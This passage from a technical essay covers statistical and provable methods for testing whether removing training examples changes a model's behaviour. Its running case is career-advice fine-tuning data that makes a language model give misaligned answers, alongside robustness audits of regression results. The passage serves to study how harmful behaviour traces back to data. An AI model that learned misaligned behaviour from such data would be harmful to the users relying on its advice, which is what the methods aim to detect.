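Averaging over 12 models divides this by √12, to 0.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is √2 times as large, or about 1.0 point. By this calculation, a five-point effect is five standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance.

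But the answers are not independent, because there are ten to each of 44 questions, and some questions draw misaligned answers far more often than others. This doesn't matter if the developer cares only about those 44 questions, but they are a small sample for a claim about the model's behaviour in general. If a model always answered a given question the same way, ten answers would carry no more information than one, and the standard error for one model would be 7.5 points instead of 2.4.

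Training more models doesn't reduce the error from using a limited set of questions, because they all answer the same ones. Comparing two groups of models cancels part of this error, since a question that is difficult for one group is usually difficult for the other. The rest comes from differences between questions in the effect of removing the data. If that effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, its average over 44 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

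Differences between seeds add more uncertainty. If the true misalignment rates of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 12 models rises from 1.0 to 2.3 points, and to 2.7 once the variation between questions is included. A five-point effect would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance. The 15-point gap between removing the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring career advice would still be more than five standard errors from zero.

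The 12 runs may also provide fewer than 12 independent results, because they combine four initialisations with three data orders. If initialisation caused all the variation between runs, there would be only four. Using the same initialisations in both groups and comparing matching runs removes some of the error due to initialisation.

A developer can estimate the number of models in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

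15.7 × (s² + 2.4²) / δ²

models, where s is the standard deviation between seeds in points. The table ignores variation between questions.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Models per group, 5-point effect | Models per group, 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 23 |
| 2 | 7 | 38 |
| 5 | 20 | 121 |
| 10 | 67 | 415 |

Asking each model more questions does little to reduce the number of models needed. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, even unlimited questions would only lower that number from 20 per group to 16. Training two groups of 20 takes less than seven hours at ten minutes a run, so this check is practical for a small fine-tuning experiment.

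When a developer tries many filters, a useless one can appear to work by chance. With 12 models per filter and the same spread between seeds, the best-scoring of 20 useless filters would appear to lower misalignment by about three points. The developer should choose the filter and the amount to remove in advance, or retest the best-scoring one with new seeds.

For the career advice, the evidence for a real effect includes more than the five-point figure. The scores also put the highest and lowest fifths in the right order for all ten of the other models that Paulo and colleagues tested. If the scores were useless and the comparisons independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The comparisons share data and questions, so the true probability is higher, but the consistency is still good evidence that the ranking is better than chance.

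### Outcomes that an average hides

Training with more seeds gives a more accurate average outcome, but a developer usually releases a single model. Removing examples can make the outcome of a single training run much harder to predict without changing the average. An attribution method that predicts averages would then give those examples a total score of zero.

Distributional attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed, addresses this case. It treats a trained model's behaviour as a random draw and estimates how removing data changes the distribution of those draws, including their spread. A developer could then ask which examples raise the chance of a very bad training run.

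Checking a prediction about rare failures takes more retraining than checking one about an average. If one run in 20 goes badly wrong, a set of 12 runs will include no failures more than half the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Proving that no small set is responsible

Sometimes a developer wants to show the opposite, that no small group of examples is responsible. A search that finds a responsible set gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest such set. Ruling out small sets requires a lower limit, which is a proof that no set below that size changes the conclusion.

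Published studies have confused the two. One study of how the end of racial segregation laws affected the imprisonment of Black people in the American South used a first-order search and reported that at least 19% of its data would have to be removed to change the result. Freund and Hopkins, in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that removing less than 6% was enough.

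Several groups have developed algorithms for linear regression that prove lower limits on how many data points must be removed before a coefficient changes sign. Moitra and Rohatgi let data weights take any value between 0 and 1. For a fixed choice of coefficients, the conditions for a least-squares fit are linear in the weights, so a standard optimisation method can find the smallest amount of data that must be removed. Their algorithm divides the space of possible coefficients into regions and bounds that amount in each.

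In regressions of Boston house values on two features, Moitra and Rohatgi proved that some conclusions would hold even if half the data were removed. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of predictors. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the running time of any exact algorithm must grow in much the same way. They obtained no useful limits with more than three predictors.

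Freund and Hopkins gave the problem to the optimisation program Gurobi, which repeatedly splits the range of possible solutions and discards any part that provably contains nothing better than the best set found so far. If it finishes, the upper and lower limits meet. Gurobi found the exact answer for all seven microcredit trials, but gave no useful lower limit for the imprisonment data, which has 48 predictors.

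*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, by Rubinstein and Hopkins, copes with hundreds of predictors by bounding what the first-order estimate leaves out. After rescaling the data so that it supplies one unit of curvature in every direction, they prove that for any k points

true change ≤ (sum of the k highest influence scores) + M₂M₃ / (1 − M₁).

M₁ is an upper bound on the curvature that k points can supply in any direction, and must be below 1. M₂ bounds the points' combined pull on the coefficients, and M₃ bounds how much removing them changes the curvature that affects the coefficient in question. The algorithm computes all three from the overlaps between pairs of points, and any error makes them too high.

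For example, suppose a coefficient is 1.0 and the 50 highest scores add up to 0.6. If M₁ is 0.2, M₂ is 0.8 and M₃ is 0.3, the correction is at most 0.3. Removing any 50 points can therefore lower the coefficient by at most 0.9, so its sign cannot change. If M₁ were 0.5, the limit would be 1.08, which is larger than the coefficient, and the algorithm could not determine whether the sign can change.

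This basic version fails when a small set could include a whole category, such as every observation from one country, because deleting the category removes all the curvature in one direction. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles categories separately and produced these limits:

| Regression | Observations | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political freedom and reported economic growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
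| Mexican cash transfers, better-off neighbours, an earlier period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Mexican cash transfers, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |

In the second row the two limits are equal, so the minimum is exactly five observations. In the other rows, the true minimum lies between the two limits. The proofs hold for the actual dataset and require no assumption about where it came from.

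Konrad and Kuschnig's exact algorithm also proves lower limits on how many points it takes to change the sign of a single coefficient, as long as the adjustments for other predictors are held fixed. If the best set of a given size does not change the sign, no other set of that size can. In their test on a billion points, the algorithm chose the best million in about ten seconds.

In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove that removing a very small share of the data will probably change least-squares coefficients very little if observations are independent, extreme values are rare and no predictors nearly duplicate each other. But removing a fixed share can change them substantially, however large the dataset is.

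If a handful of deletions can change a result, that therefore suggests one of these conditions has failed. In the cash-transfer data, many of the influential households had consumption 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean. In the economic growth data, the influential observations came from a few countries and years. When Azar and colleagues used a loss that limits the influence of extreme values, reversing the cash-transfer results took roughly two to six times as many deletions.

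### Why the proofs stop short of large networks

No comparable proofs are known for large language models. The regression proofs start from an exact formula for the effect of removing a group, and neural networks have no such formula. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave even logistic regression to future work. Their algorithm also compares every pair of observations, so ten million texts would require a table with 10^14 entries.

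*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does apply to neural networks. At each training step, it calculates a range for each parameter that is certain to contain the parameter's value no matter which examples are removed, up to a given number. If the behaviour is the same throughout the final ranges, removing up to that many examples cannot change it. Any guarantee the method gives is correct, but it may fail to give one even when no such removal would change the behaviour.

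The ranges have to cover combinations of parameter values that no actual training run would produce, and this excess can build up from step to step. Fine-tuning on the 5,900 pieces of career advice takes 369 steps. If the ranges widened by 1% at each step, they would be 39 times as wide by the end. At 5%, they would be about 66 million times as wide and would give no information about the model. Sosnin and colleagues can tighten the ranges with optimisation that takes more computation, but that makes long runs even harder.

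A developer could also get a guarantee by changing the model. They could divide the career advice into 20 separate parts, train a model on each with fixed seeds, and take the majority vote of their outputs. Deleting one example affects only one model, so if all 20 agree, deleting any nine examples cannot change the majority. However, this guarantee applies to the group of models, not to the single model that produced the harmful behaviour.

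The same idea provides informal evidence about a single model. A random 5% of the career advice was enough to cause misalignment. If the advice is split into 20 parts of that size and each is enough by itself, deleting any 19 examples leaves at least one part intact. The misalignment might still disappear, because the other examples could suppress it, but it is unlikely to depend on a few particular examples.

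### When methods disagree

Comparing the rankings of different attribution methods requires no retraining. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned separately for five tasks, using 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text representations from a separate model, and shared words.

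Methods in the same family agreed moderately in their document rankings, while methods from different families agreed little. This pattern was similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, compared with 50% for guessing. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text representations.

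Rankings from gradient similarity and a version corrected for curvature had almost no correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But their test fits a separate predictor for each model answer, and that predictor can learn to reverse an order. If two rankings matched for half the answers and were exact opposites for the rest, their average correlation would be zero, but each would predict the other perfectly. An investigator who does not know when to reverse the ranking could not use one method in place of the other.

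Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of accuracy, since methods in one family can share the same error. Two unrelated rankings of the career advice would also share about 236 of their top 1,180 examples by chance. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim, which is a good reason to choose the method before seeing results.

Benchmarks can help with that choice. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the documents behind a fact. The fact-finding task is designed to reward word matching less than earlier benchmarks did. No method was best at everything, and simple methods that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on how the tests were set up. A high score on *DATE-LM* is a reason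 to try a method on a similar problem, but it does not confirm any particular attribution.

If the developer can run only a few retraining runs, the most informative test compares the methods on the examples where they disagree. The developer trains one group of models without the examples that only the first method flagged, and another without an equal number that only the second flagged. Deleting the examples that both methods flagged cannot show which method is better.

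When retraining is too expensive, as it usually is for pretraining data, the developer can use conflicting lists of flagged texts only to choose what to read. Fine-tuning one copy of an existing model on the flagged texts and another on random texts can show whether the flagged texts can produce the behaviour, but not whether they originally did. Until better evidence is available, the developer can still remove texts that are objectionable for other reasons, or train the finished model against the behaviour, since neither step requires knowing the source.
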